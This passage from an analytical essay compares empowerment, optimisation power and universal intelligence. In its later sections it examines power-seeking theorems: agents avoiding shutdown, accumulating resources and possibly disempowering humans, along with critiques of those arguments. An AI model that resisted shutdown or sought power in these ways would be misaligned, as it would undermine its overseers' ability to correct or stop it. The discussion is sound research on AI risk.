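An animal that touches a fire moves away because it feels pain, not because it has estimated its risk of death. Salge and colleagues suggest that empowerment could be a similar stand-in for survival, but for situations in general. They distinguish a *behavioural* hypothesis, that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, from an *evolutionary* one, that natural selection tends to increase organisms' empowerment.

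The evolutionary hypothesis concerns how well an animal's senses fit its actions. In their other 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues simulated an agent near a source whose signal weakened with distance. The agent's sensor had up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around its body and registered only which detector received the strongest signal. An evolutionary search rearranged the detectors to maximise four-step empowerment, with a small penalty for each detector.

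Near the source, the search produced a compact cluster of detectors that roughly located the source. Far away, it produced an arc that indicated only the direction. In the 2008 paper, the change from cluster to arc happened about 12 cells from the source. Nobody had programmed either design. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that a similar pressure might help explain the variety of senses in nature.

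The search shows which sensors have high empowerment, but an organism's survival may depend on other things. Klyubin and colleagues consider an animal with eyes that lives in total darkness. If eyes take resources to maintain, selection for empowerment would remove them, much as fish in dark caves have lost theirs. But if the animal could produce a flash and see it, selection for empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes even if the flash served no other purpose, which natural selection presumably wouldn't do.

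Most of the evidence available in 2013 came from simulations whose designers had chosen empowerment as the objective. Salge and colleagues propose a better test: evolve simulated organisms for some other objective and check whether their empowerment rises anyway. Klyubin and colleagues thought it unlikely that organisms measure empowerment directly, and proposed only that evolution might produce behaviour that approximately maximises it.

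More recently, Modirshanechi (2025) tested a related measure with an adjustable parameter in an experiment where people chose between possible and certain access to future rewards. The measure predicted more than 80% of their decisions, and the parameter varied with their scores on a standard survey of how far people believe they control what happens to them. This suggests that something like empowerment affects human choices. But a measure with a parameter that varies from person to person fits the data more easily than a fixed one, and the result doesn't settle whether empowerment guided evolution.

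### Sensors, actions, horizon and model

An agent's empowerment value can depend as much on the choice of sensor, horizon, available actions and model as on the world.

The sensor determines which results count as different. Klyubin and colleagues compare turning a page with the left hand and with the right. These are one option for a sensor that registers only the page, but two for a person who can also feel their hands. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any effect of it, directly or indirectly. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately left out such effects so that an agent could calculate the measure from its own experience. The omission is serious for anyone else affected, because an agent whose sensor always gives the same reading has an empowerment of 0 bits, however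 much damage it can do.

A sensor can also make empowerment too high. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that can sense every action it has taken. On the five-step grid, it can tell all 3,125 of its action sequences apart, so its empowerment is log₂ 3,125 = 11.6 bits everywhere. By the same calculation, it would still have 11.6 bits if it were locked in a single cell.

An agent's empowerment also depends on its available actions, up to the limit set by its sensor. In a second experiment with the signal source, Klyubin and colleagues kept a 16-state sensor fixed and evolved the agent's actions instead. With jumps of at most four cells in each direction, the best agents had 4 bits of empowerment near the source but only 2.81 bits when they started 20 cells away, because they couldn't get around to the other side in time. When the researchers allowed longer jumps, empowerment rose to 4 bits,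 the most a 16-state sensor can carry, at every position they tried. Many different sets of actions reached this score.

Klyubin and colleagues call the horizon, n, the main free variable of the measure. For example, a predator that chases its prey uses time and energy, so its short-term empowerment falls. If it catches and eats the prey, it will live longer and have more options later, so the chase raises its empowerment over a long enough horizon.

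Lengthening the horizon can make empowerment less informative. In the ten-by-ten maze, an agent with enough steps could reach all 100 cells from anywhere. Every cell would then have an empowerment of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods so powerful that they had to work through limited human fighters to play a meaningful part in the Trojan War.

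An agent's calculation of its own empowerment also depends on its model of the world. A prisoner who wrongly believes that the door is locked will underestimate their empowerment. The method can also introduce errors, because a programmer has to group the results of continuous movements in order to count them. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with positions rounded to whole numbers. At 1.0 it seems to have no influence, since 0.8 and 1.2 both round to 1. At 1.5 it seems to have 1 bit, since 1.3 rounds to 1 and 1.7 rounds to 2. The line is the same everywhere, so the difference comes entirely from the rounding. If the groups are too small, each sequence of actions may seem to have a unique result only because nobody has tried it often enough. The estimate is then the logarithm of the number of sequences, whatever the situation.

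Empowerment values are therefore comparable only if the sensor, actions, horizon and modelling method are the same. Klyubin and colleagues are right that the measure is universal in the sense that one formula applies to every agent, but the formula doesn't give an agent in a given place one correct value.

### Reacting to events and to other agents

In the original, *open-loop* definition, the agent chooses all n actions in advance and doesn't look at its sensor until the end. Real agents usually react along the way. In the lamp room with the randomly reversed switch, an open-loop agent has an empowerment of 0 bits even with two steps, because it can't learn how the switch is wired before choosing its actions. A *closed-loop* agent has 1 bit, because it can flip the switch, see what the lamp does and then set the lamp as it likes.

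Salge and colleagues report that Capdepuy used *directed information*, a version of mutual information that accounts for the order of events, to simplify the calculation of closed-loop empowerment. He also found an example in which feedback increased empowerment. Salge and colleagues expected the closed-loop value to differ little from the open-loop value in most cases and to take much more computation. The lamp room suggests that the difference can be large when an agent starts without knowing something it could quickly discover. This matters to anyone who uses an open-loop value to judge an agent's influence.

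Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, revisit the original formulation's reliance on open-loop actions and propose *process empowerment* as a more robust source of motivation. Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, also build on directed information. They define an agent's *plasticity* as how much its observations influence its actions, using the same measure as empowerment but in the opposite direction. Their main result is a tension between the two, which designers of agents need to take into account. An agent has to respond to its surroundings to learn from them, but if it only responds, it has little room to influence them.

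Empowerment is harder to define when there are other agents, because the effects of one agent's actions depend on what the others do. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and flipping either one turns the lamp on or off. If the person at the top leaves their switch alone, the person at the bottom has 1 bit of empowerment. If the person at the top flips theirs at random 10% of the time, the person at the bottom has 0.53 bits. If they flip it half the time, the person at the bottom has 0. Calculating one person's empowerment therefore requires an assumption about how the other behaves.

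Capdepuy studied what happens when several agents each maximise their own empowerment. According to Salge and colleagues, the result depends heavily on the scenario. Sometimes one agent can gain only at another's expense, and sometimes selfish behaviour gives every agent high empowerment. In one simulation, the agents could sense only how many others were in each direction. An agent far from the others had nothing to sense, and an agent in a crowd couldn't move. The agents evolved to form intricate structures that kept them close together but free to move.

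### Estimates for large worlds

Most physical quantities, such as force and position, are continuous. If an agent could choose a force with infinite precision and read its effect without noise, a single action could carry unlimited information, and the agent's empowerment would be infinite. Calculations therefore need some noise and a limit on the agent's actions.

Salge and colleagues describe a case that is quick to solve. They assume that the sensor readings are a linear function of the actions plus random noise:

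S = TA + Z

A is a list of numbers, such as the forces of several motors, and S is a list of readings. The matrix T gives the effect of each force on each reading, and Z is noise with a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The *power* of the actions, meaning their average squared size, can't exceed P. A standard operation on the matrix separates this system into independent channels. Each channel i has a gain gᵢ, which measures how strongly it amplifies the power of an action relative to the noise. The empowerment is

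E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ), over all ways of dividing P into shares Pᵢ

The best division comes from *water-filling*. All the power goes to the channel with the highest gain until the return from adding more falls to that of the next channel. The two then share further power until their return falls to that of the third, and so on. With gains of 4 and 1, for example, the stronger channel gets the first 0.75 units, and the rest is split equally.

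The power limit can change which situation has more empowerment. Suppose one situation offers a single channel with a gain of 4, and another offers two channels with gains of 2 each. With 1 unit of power, the first has 1.16 bits of empowerment and the second has 1. With 8 units, the first has 2.52 bits and the second has 3.17.

Salge and colleagues found such a reversal with a motorised pendulum. With a weak motor, a controller that maximised empowerment swung the pendulum up and kept it upright. With a stronger motor, it could leave the pendulum hanging at the bottom, where it now had plenty of options. They acknowledge that they chose this kind of power limit because it makes the problem solvable, while a real motor has a fixed minimum and maximum. The linear assumption also smooths over sudden new options, such as coming within reach of a movable box.

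Other methods make weaker assumptions. Jung and colleagues sampled the results of representative actions, which doesn't require the world to be linear, but their calculations were too slow to run on a robot as it moved. Anthony and colleagues extended the horizon by keeping only the few action sequences that contributed most to empowerment, then searching further from where they ended. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm for calculating empowerment in systems that change continuously under an agent's control.

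None of this works directly for an agent that sees the world through a camera and has no table of probabilities. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that learns from experience instead. They start from the fact that mutual information is symmetric. One can ask how much the actions tell about the final state, or how much the final state tells about the actions:

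I(A;S) = H(A) − H(A|S)

The second term is the uncertainty about the actions that remains for an ideal observer who sees where the agent started and where it ended up. Calculating it exactly requires the true odds of each sequence given the final state, which nobody knows. Mohamed and Rezende replace the ideal observer with a *decoder*, a neural network that guesses the sequence. If q(a|s) is the probability that the decoder gives to the sequence the agent really used, then

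I(A;S) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(a|s)]

The two sides are equal if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. Any error makes the right-hand side smaller, so it is a *lower bound* on the mutual information. The agent can estimate this bound by acting and recording the results.

Training alternates between two steps. First, the decoder learns to guess sequences from past experience. Then the agent shifts its choices towards the sequences that the decoder can identify, because those have distinctive results. Another network learns to estimate the empowerment of each state directly, so that the agent doesn't have to repeat the procedure in each one. Mohamed and Rezende report that their method led to the same behaviour as the exact calculation on problems small enough to allow one, and that it also worked on larger problems with images as input.

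### Why a lower bound can't certify a ceiling

A lower bound suits an agent that is trying to increase its empowerment, because the true value is at least as high as the bound. If the agent overlooks some options, it only misses an opportunity.

The bound is much less useful for showing that an agent has *little* influence, as proposals to penalise or cap empowerment require. Suppose the agent on the open grid has one action sequence for reaching each of the 61 cells and uses them all equally often. With a perfect decoder, the bound is 5.93 bits. With a decoder that gives the right sequence a probability of one half, it is 4.93 bits. With a decoder that ignores the final position and guesses uniformly among the 61 sequences, it is 0. The agent can reach the same cells in all three cases, so a low value may mean only that the decoder is poor.

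The estimate can also be low because the agent never tried the right actions. Suppose a ten-digit code gives access to a control panel that can produce a million different readings. Over a horizon long enough to enter the code and use the panel, an agent has at least 19.9 bits of empowerment. If the agent had never entered the code, an estimate based on its experience would leave out the panel. Training the decoder longer wouldn't help, because it can learn only from action sequences the agent has used.

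In practice, an estimate based on a lower bound can still be too high. Mohamed and Rezende's final network only approximates the bound, so its output for a particular state may be above or below the true value. An average over a limited number of trials can also be too high by chance.

Guaranteeing that empowerment is below some limit requires an *upper* bound. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm provides one in every round, but it needs the probability of every sensor reading given every action sequence, and the bound is only as reliable as those probabilities. If the model leaves out the control panel, the bound doesn't include any influence the agent could gain by using it. A cruder upper bound needs no model, because empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences or the logarithm of the number of sensor readings. For an agent with five actions and a horizon of five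 steps, the limit from action sequences is 11.6 bits. For a horizon of 100 steps it is 232 bits, enough to distinguish about 10⁷⁰ outcomes, so it rules out almost nothing.

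## The three measures compared on one small example

A keypad with eight keys is simple enough to compare the three measures by hand. Someone presses one key, once, and sees what happens. The pad controls one of three machines:

- A drinks machine gives a different drink for each key, and key 5 gives tea.
- A vault opens if someone presses key 5. The other seven keys do nothing.
- A faulty drinks machine gives one of the eight drinks at random, whichever key someone presses.

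The person likes tea best and wants the vault open. The working drinks machine gives them log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, because they can produce eight different results. The vault gives them log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The faulty machine gives them 0 bits, because no key changes the odds of any drink.

The optimisation power someone shows by getting the result they want also depends on the baseline. We can use the probability of each result if they pressed a key at random, or we can count every possible result once, as in Yudkowsky's simplest version.

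| Machine | Empowerment | Best result, compared with random pressing | Best result, compared with equally likely results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drinks machine | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Vault | 1 bit | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Faulty drinks machine | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

Random pressing would produce the best result one time in eight on every machine, so that result always scores 3 bits. A lucky cup of tea from the faulty machine therefore scores as much as a deliberate one from the working machine. Over many presses, someone who always presses key 5 averages 3 bits per press from the working machine, but only 1.1 from the faulty one if they rank all eight drinks. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* noticed that the bits add up when an optimiser solves the same puzzle repeatedly, and suggested dividing by the number of runs. The commenter added that a few runs may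 still give a misleading average, because an unreliable optimiser can be unlucky.

Another commenter there asked how games differ, from fair roulette, where intelligence makes no difference, through blackjack to chess and Go. Empowerment measures part of this difference. The faulty machine is like the roulette wheel in that skill would not improve the odds of getting tea.

Optimisation power can also differ between actions that are equally easy. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons side by side, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first button scores far more. Similarly, on the working drinks machine, the person's favourite drink, tea, scores 3 bits, their second-favourite 2, their fourth-favourite 1 and their least favourite 0. Their empowerment is 3 bits whichever drinks they prefer.

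### Capacity and the choice of baseline

For the vault, empowerment and the score against equally likely results are both 1 bit. A general result about channel capacity explains why. It uses the *divergence*, which measures how far an action moves the odds of the results away from a baseline:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log₂ [p(s) / q(s)]

Here p(s) is the probability of result s after the action, and q(s) is its probability under the baseline. The divergence is the average extra surprise, in bits, for someone who expects q when the real odds are p. If an action makes one result certain, the divergence is log₂ (1/q(s)). This is also the optimisation power of that result for an agent who likes it best. Capacity can then be written as

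C = min over q of max over a of D(p(·|a) ‖ q)

For each baseline q, some action a moves the odds furthest from q. The capacity, C bits, is the size of this largest move for the baseline that makes it smallest. So for any baseline, at least one action moves the odds C bits or more away from it.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, take this identity from Cover and Thomas's standard textbook on information theory and trace it to earlier work by Gallager and Ryabko. They compare it to choosing where to build a facility. A town might put its fire station where the furthest house is as close as possible. In this comparison, the houses are the odds that different actions produce, the station is the baseline, and the distance to the furthest house is the capacity.

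The vault has only two results, so the identity is easy to check.

| Baseline chance that the vault opens | Divergence for key 5 | Divergence for any other key | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 3 bits | 0.19 bits | 3 bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 9/10 | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |

No baseline can bring the last column below 1 bit, because "open" and "shut" can't both have a probability above one half.

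The general proof begins with the choice of actions that achieves capacity. For the vault, this means pressing key 5 half the time and some other key half the time. The average divergence of these actions from any baseline q is

C + D(average odds ‖ q)

where the average odds are those that this mixture of actions produces. A divergence is never negative, so the average is at least C, and at least one action must reach the average. With a baseline of 1/8, the average for the vault is 1.60 bits. Of these, 1 is the capacity and 0.60 is the divergence of even odds from the baseline.

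The average odds are a baseline that achieves exactly C. If any action had a divergence of more than C from them, using that action a little more often would increase the mutual information, which is impossible because it is already at its maximum. Eysenbach and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that choose between whole policies. They show that all the policies in the best mixture are equally far from the average, and that no other policy is further away.

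They use this to study how an agent can prepare for a task before it knows what the task is. The agent learns a set of policies, called skills, that lead to states as different from one another as possible. Their main theorem is that the average of these skills is the best starting point for the worst possible reward function. They score a starting point by the reward the agent still misses after adapting, plus the divergence between its old and new behaviour, so a lower score is better.

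Someone who habitually opens the vault half the time is 1 bit away from both always opening it and never opening it. Someone who presses keys at random is only 0.19 bits from never opening it but 3 bits from always opening it. Capacity is therefore the number of bits needed, in the worst case, to switch from the best habit to a newly assigned goal.

This gives some support to the idea that empowerment measures preparedness, but the theorem has narrow assumptions. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that it describes an idealised learner that can directly adjust how often it visits each state. They also show that the learned skills do not cover every task. Except in special cases, there are at most as many distinct skills as states, while the number of policies that are best for some reward can grow exponentially with the number of states.

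### What the link doesn't guarantee

Capacity is a lower bound on the largest move an agent can make away from a baseline, but the agent may not want that move. If the vault would open nine times in ten anyway, an agent that wants it open scores only 0.15 bits by opening it. Keeping it shut would score 3.32 bits, but only an agent that wants it shut would choose to do that.

Optimisation power can exceed capacity. The person at the vault has an empowerment of 1 bit but can reliably score 3 bits of optimisation power against a baseline of random pressing. With a thousand keys, of which one opens the vault, their empowerment would still be 1 bit, but opening it would score about 10 bits. If the baseline is that nobody presses anything, the vault never opens in the baseline, so opening it has infinite optimisation power.

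A badly chosen baseline can make it look as though someone influenced the faulty drinks machine. Suppose an observer expects tea half the time and each of the other drinks one time in fourteen. The distribution of drinks for every key then diverges from the baseline by 0.46 bits, because the observer was wrong about the machine. All the keys have the same effect, so the person's empowerment is still 0.

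Another problem is that an observer who knows the person always presses key 5 isn't surprised when the vault opens. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* found it strange that learning more about an agent makes its results look less optimised. A second commenter replied that the baseline should be what the observer would expect if no optimiser were present, regardless of what the observer knows about the real agent. This reply seems right, but it leaves open whether "no optimiser" at the vault means random pressing or no pressing at all.

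### Influence and competence

The vault gives the person 1 bit of empowerment whether or not they know which key opens it, because the calculation uses the vault's actual wiring and the person can use key 5 either way.

As with the secretly reversed lamp switch, an agent that calculates its empowerment from its own knowledge can get a lower number. If it thinks each key is equally likely to be the right one, every key seems to open the vault with probability 1/8, so its empowerment is 0. A hint that narrows the choice to two keys raises this to 0.32 bits, and learning the right key raises it to 1 bit. Salge and colleagues give the general rule, which they credit to Capdepuy, that an agent's empowerment given partial knowledge of the world's state is, on average, at least what it would be with no knowledge and at most what it would be with full knowledge.

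Neither calculation tests whether the agent can *find* the key, whereas universal intelligence gives a higher score to policies that do. Suppose there are eight equally weighted vaults, each with a different right key, and each gives a reward of 1 the first time it opens. With one press per vault, every policy scores 1/8, because the agent has no chance to learn. With eight presses, "always press 5" still scores 1/8, pressing at random scores 0.66, and trying each key in turn scores 1. The agent's empowerment in each vault is the same under all three policies.

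Commenters under *Measuring Optimization Power* described more extreme cases. One compared Einstein with a village idiot who has learned the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. If the two stood at the vault and only the idiot knew the key, the wiring would give both 1 bit of empowerment. The idiot would get 3 bits of optimisation power on the first press, while Einstein would have a one in eight chance of doing so. But Einstein would probably do better over a long series of unfamiliar vaults.

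Another commenter imagined a vastly intelligent AI on a disk, with sensors and a power supply but no internet connection, robot arm or contact with people. The commenter objected that defining intelligence as optimisation would exclude this AI, because it can't steer anything. Its empowerment over the outside world is 0. Its universal intelligence could still be very high, because under Legg and Hutter's definition a policy's score depends on how it performs in every environment, and being unable to act in this one barely lowers it.

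The opposite extreme is a toddler at a console with 1,024 keys, each with its own result, which gives the toddler 10 bits of empowerment. If the toddler presses keys at random, their optimisation power against a baseline of random pressing averages only about 1.4 bits, however one ranks the results. This random policy would also have low universal intelligence. But the toddler is as likely to cause the worst result as the best, so someone deciding who may enter the room should consider what the console can do as well as how capable each person is.

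In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky also requires intelligence to work across domains, so success at one vault wouldn't be enough. A commenter suggested defining optimisation power relative to a whole class of problems, and another replied that one could do this with a simplicity weighting and a simple reference machine. Such a measure would score an agent's average performance, much as universal intelligence does, and its rankings could also depend on the choice of machine.

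### Luck, ignorance and stakes

As with Yudkowsky's switch that saves the world, opening the vault gets the same optimisation power score whether the vault holds a biscuit or nuclear launch codes. The person's empowerment is also the same. Universal intelligence can reflect the difference only through the rewards, whose total can't exceed 1 however much is at stake.

Another commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a particular coin from landing heads on its next flip. Its optimisation power can be only about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that collects its energy) to keep checking that the coin is gone. That score would not reflect the growth in the AI's empowerment, which could be enormous because the energy would give it many more options.

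| | Universal intelligence | Optimisation power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | A policy | An outcome | A situation |
| What someone must supply | A reference machine, which sets the weights of the environments | A ranking of outcomes and a baseline | The available actions, a sensor, a horizon and a model of the world |
| Effect of luck | None, because value is an average | Counts in full for a single outcome | None |
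| Effect of ignorance | Lowers the score if the policy doesn't learn what it needs | None, if the outcome is the same | None if the calculation uses the actual odds, but can lower the value if it uses only what the agent knows |
| Effect of stakes | Only through rewards, which total at most 1 | None, if the ranking and baseline stay the same | None |

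## Whether capable agents seek influence

The AI that builds a Dyson sphere to keep watch over one coin has a trivial goal but ends up with enormous influence. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that capable agents would often behave like this, because some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. Researchers call this idea *instrumental convergence*. A robot can't fetch coffee or make paperclips once someone has switched it off, so staying on helps with either goal. Resources and information are similarly useful. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that many if not all of these intermediate goals are forms of power.

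The argument in its simplest form is that an agent with more options can still do whatever it could have done with fewer. If it chooses well, the extra options can't lower its expected reward and may raise it. But this argument covers only cases where one set of options includes the other. Gaining options usually takes time and means giving up other options, so predicting an agent's choice requires a way to compare sets that don't overlap.

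### POWER, or attainable reward averaged over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and call their measure of it POWER. Their agent moves between a finite number of states. A goal is a reward function R, which gives each state a reward, and V*(s, R) is the largest total discounted reward that any policy can expect from state s. Then

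POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, R) − R(s)]

where E averages over a chosen distribution of reward functions, and γ is the factor that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect which state it is in now. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues' main example can be pictured as a robot in a hallway with three exits. One leads to permanent shutdown, and the other two lead to rooms the robot can never leave. The right-hand room has two places, and the robot can stay in either. The left-hand room also has two places, but the robot can stay in only one and must return to it immediately after visiting the other. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the robot cares almost entirely about its long-run average reward.

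| Exit | Where the robot can spend its time | POWER after taking it | Reward functions for which it is the best exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Only the "off" state | 0.50 | 24% |
| Left room | One place, or alternating between two | 0.58 | 29% |
| Right room | Either of two places | 0.67 | 47% |

Shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a random number between 0 and 1. The right room has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. In the left room, the robot gets only half the benefit when the second place has the higher reward.

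The theorems don't depend on uniform rewards. The right room *contains a copy* of the left, meaning that after some labels are swapped, the robot can do everything on the right that it could do on the left. If a reward function makes the left room better than the right, swapping the rewards of the left room's places with those of their counterparts on the right makes the right room better. Each reward function that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right.

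The rewards in any reward function can be reassigned among the states in different ways. If one action's options contain a copy of another's, at least as many of the possible reassignments favour the action with more options as favour the other. This holds for every discount factor, provided the agent can reach the states each action leads to only by taking that action. States with more options also have at least as much POWER under most reassignments.

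For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, the best choice depends only on the states or cycles where it can end up. Suppose it can settle in any one of 1,000 states, including shutdown, and each state has a different reward. If those rewards are reassigned among the states in every possible way, shutdown is best in only one case in a thousand. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where a player next to a ghost can die at once or stay alive and reach thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is optimal under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

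It isn't true by definition that good policies seek POWER. In another of Turner and colleagues' graphs, one path leads to a state from which the agent can reach three final states, and a more direct path leads to only two of them. When rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, the longer path has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But it is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

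### Why Turner and colleagues didn't use empowerment

Empowerment requires someone to choose a horizon, which may be unrelated to how much the agent cares about the future. Turner and colleagues give a graph where a state's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it does not converge as the horizon grows, whereas POWER converges as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment can fail to reflect how present choices restrict later ones. Suppose one restaurant lets a diner choose either of two main courses and then either of two desserts, while a second serves each main course with a different set dessert. In both restaurants, the diner has 1 bit of empowerment over the main course and 1 bit over the dessert. But if each dish is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, the free choice is worth 1.33 on average and the set menus 1.23. POWER reflects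 this difference. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could too, if it used the whole sequence of events as the channel's output. The diner would then have 2 bits in the first restaurant and 1 in the second.

POWER requires a distribution of reward functions instead, and this choice can matter just as much. If the distribution contains only a reward for being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER.

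POWER also assumes that the agent will find the best policy for every goal. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version that uses the best policies the agent knows. In their example, one state leads to two final states, both easy to reach. Another leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 in the first state and 3/4 in the second. For an agent that has found only the easy routes, the values are 2/3 and 1/2, so it has more power in the state with fewer options.

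### Averaging over environments and averaging over goals

Universal intelligence measures a given policy by averaging its value over environments. POWER averages, over many goals in a single environment, the value of the best policy for each goal, so like empowerment it describes a situation rather than a particular policy.

The averages also use different weights. Turner and colleagues' theorems give every reassignment of rewards equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and rewarding one easily described state usually takes a shorter program than scattering rewards arbitrarily across states. On some reference machines, even an agent that switches itself off would score highly. The theorems therefore don't prove that an agent with high universal intelligence will usually preserve its options.

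### Trained agents and the counting of goals

Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument to less capable decision-makers in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They require only that a decision-maker be *retargetable*, meaning that a change to some parameter, such as its goal, can redirect it towards a larger set of outcomes. In one toy example, a rule chooses A if it is given the number 1 and B if it is given any number from 2 to 6, so five of the six settings lead to B. A rule that always chooses A isn't retargetable, because no setting changes its choice.

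Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies this reasoning to policies learned in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and warns that highly retargetable training methods may eventually produce agents that seek power over humans. Applying it to learned policies answers the objection that real agents aren't optimal. However, the argument still relies on counting settings, and developers don't choose an agent's goal by drawing a setting at random.

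*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) centres its criticism on this point. It describes an agent in the hallway that values shutdown at 3, each place in the left room at 2 and each place in the right room at 1. Most reassignments of these values would make the agent avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has. The reassignments matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. In a second example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of reassignments that favour crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime.

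Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that some reassignments may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorems don't measure how hard it is. Thorstad expects training on broad data to give capable systems a better grasp of human values. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to infect people with tumours for research. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent would do in a long task with real opportunities.

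Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how someone divides the world into states. He replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. With a hundred dream states and uniform random rewards, Dreamland would be the best exit for about 97% of reward functions. It seems that a sensible agent would treat all the dream states as much the same, which makes counting states a poor guide to what it will do about shutdown. Otherwise, designers could make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. A convincing argument would need to count differences that agents are likely to care about, and the theorems don't identify those.

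Even if power is useful for a goal, an agent might not pursue it by every available means. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but acknowledge that they don't formally understand when this happens. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

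Tarsney defends part of the original idea. He drops the assumption that goals are sums of rewards over time and considers any agent that maximises expected utility over a finite set of final outcomes. He concludes that power is a convergent goal to some extent, but that it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction is stronger for agents that could gain absolute or near-absolute power. If an option lets an agent bring about any outcome it likes, no other option can be better for it, whatever its goal.

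### Self-AIXI and the claim of an intrinsic drive

In all these arguments, influence is a means to reward. Hayashi and Takahashi claim in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) that a universal agent also seeks empowerment directly. They base this on Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023).

Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions, rather than searching through every possible sequence of them as AIXI does. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, and gives more weight to those that have predicted its past actions well. It then estimates the value of each available action, assuming it will act as ζ predicts from then on, and takes the action with the highest estimate. A chess player does something similar when they judge a move by how they would probably play afterwards, without working out every line.

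Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to this rule. If Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, and π* is AIXI's optimal policy, their agent picks the action with the highest

Q(a) − λ ln[π*(a)/ζ(a)]

where λ sets the strength of the new term. Averaged over the actions of π*, the logarithm is the divergence D(π*‖ζ), which measures how badly ζ predicts the optimal policy. Hayashi and Takahashi call this a *regulariser*, a term that nudges the agent towards a desired form. They then write variational empowerment as

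variational empowerment = mutual information − sum of D(π*‖ζ) over the horizon

This has the same form as Mohamed and Rezende's lower bound, which equals the true mutual information minus a penalty for the decoder's errors. Hayashi and Takahashi use ζ as the decoder and π* as the correct answer. They conclude that as Self-AIXI learns to act optimally, the divergence falls and the agent's variational empowerment rises.

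However, a smaller divergence means only that the agent predicts the optimal policy better. As on the open grid, a better decoder raises the bound without giving the agent anywhere new to go. To gain influence, the agent would have to move to a situation where its actions had more distinguishable effects, which would increase the mutual information. The mutual information is a separate term in Hayashi and Takahashi's equation, and their action rule doesn't include it.

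Substituting ζ for the decoder is also doubtful. A decoder infers which actions an agent took from their results, while ζ predicts the next action before the agent takes it. If a prisoner presses a lamp switch every morning and the switch doesn't work, anyone can predict the press, but no one can infer it from the state of the lamp. Hayashi and Takahashi also define a history as including the agent's actions, so under a literal reading their mutual information can be high even if the actions affect nothing else.

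The regulariser may push the agent in the wrong direction. Suppose the optimal policy chooses action A with probability 0.9 and B with 0.1, while ζ gives each 0.5. With λ = 1, the extra term lowers A's score by 0.59 and raises B's by 1.61, which favours the action the optimal policy usually avoids. A negative λ would reverse this, and Hayashi and Takahashi's appendix uses both signs. The original Self-AIXI has λ = 0, so it lacks the term.

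### Whether Self-AIXI converges to AIXI

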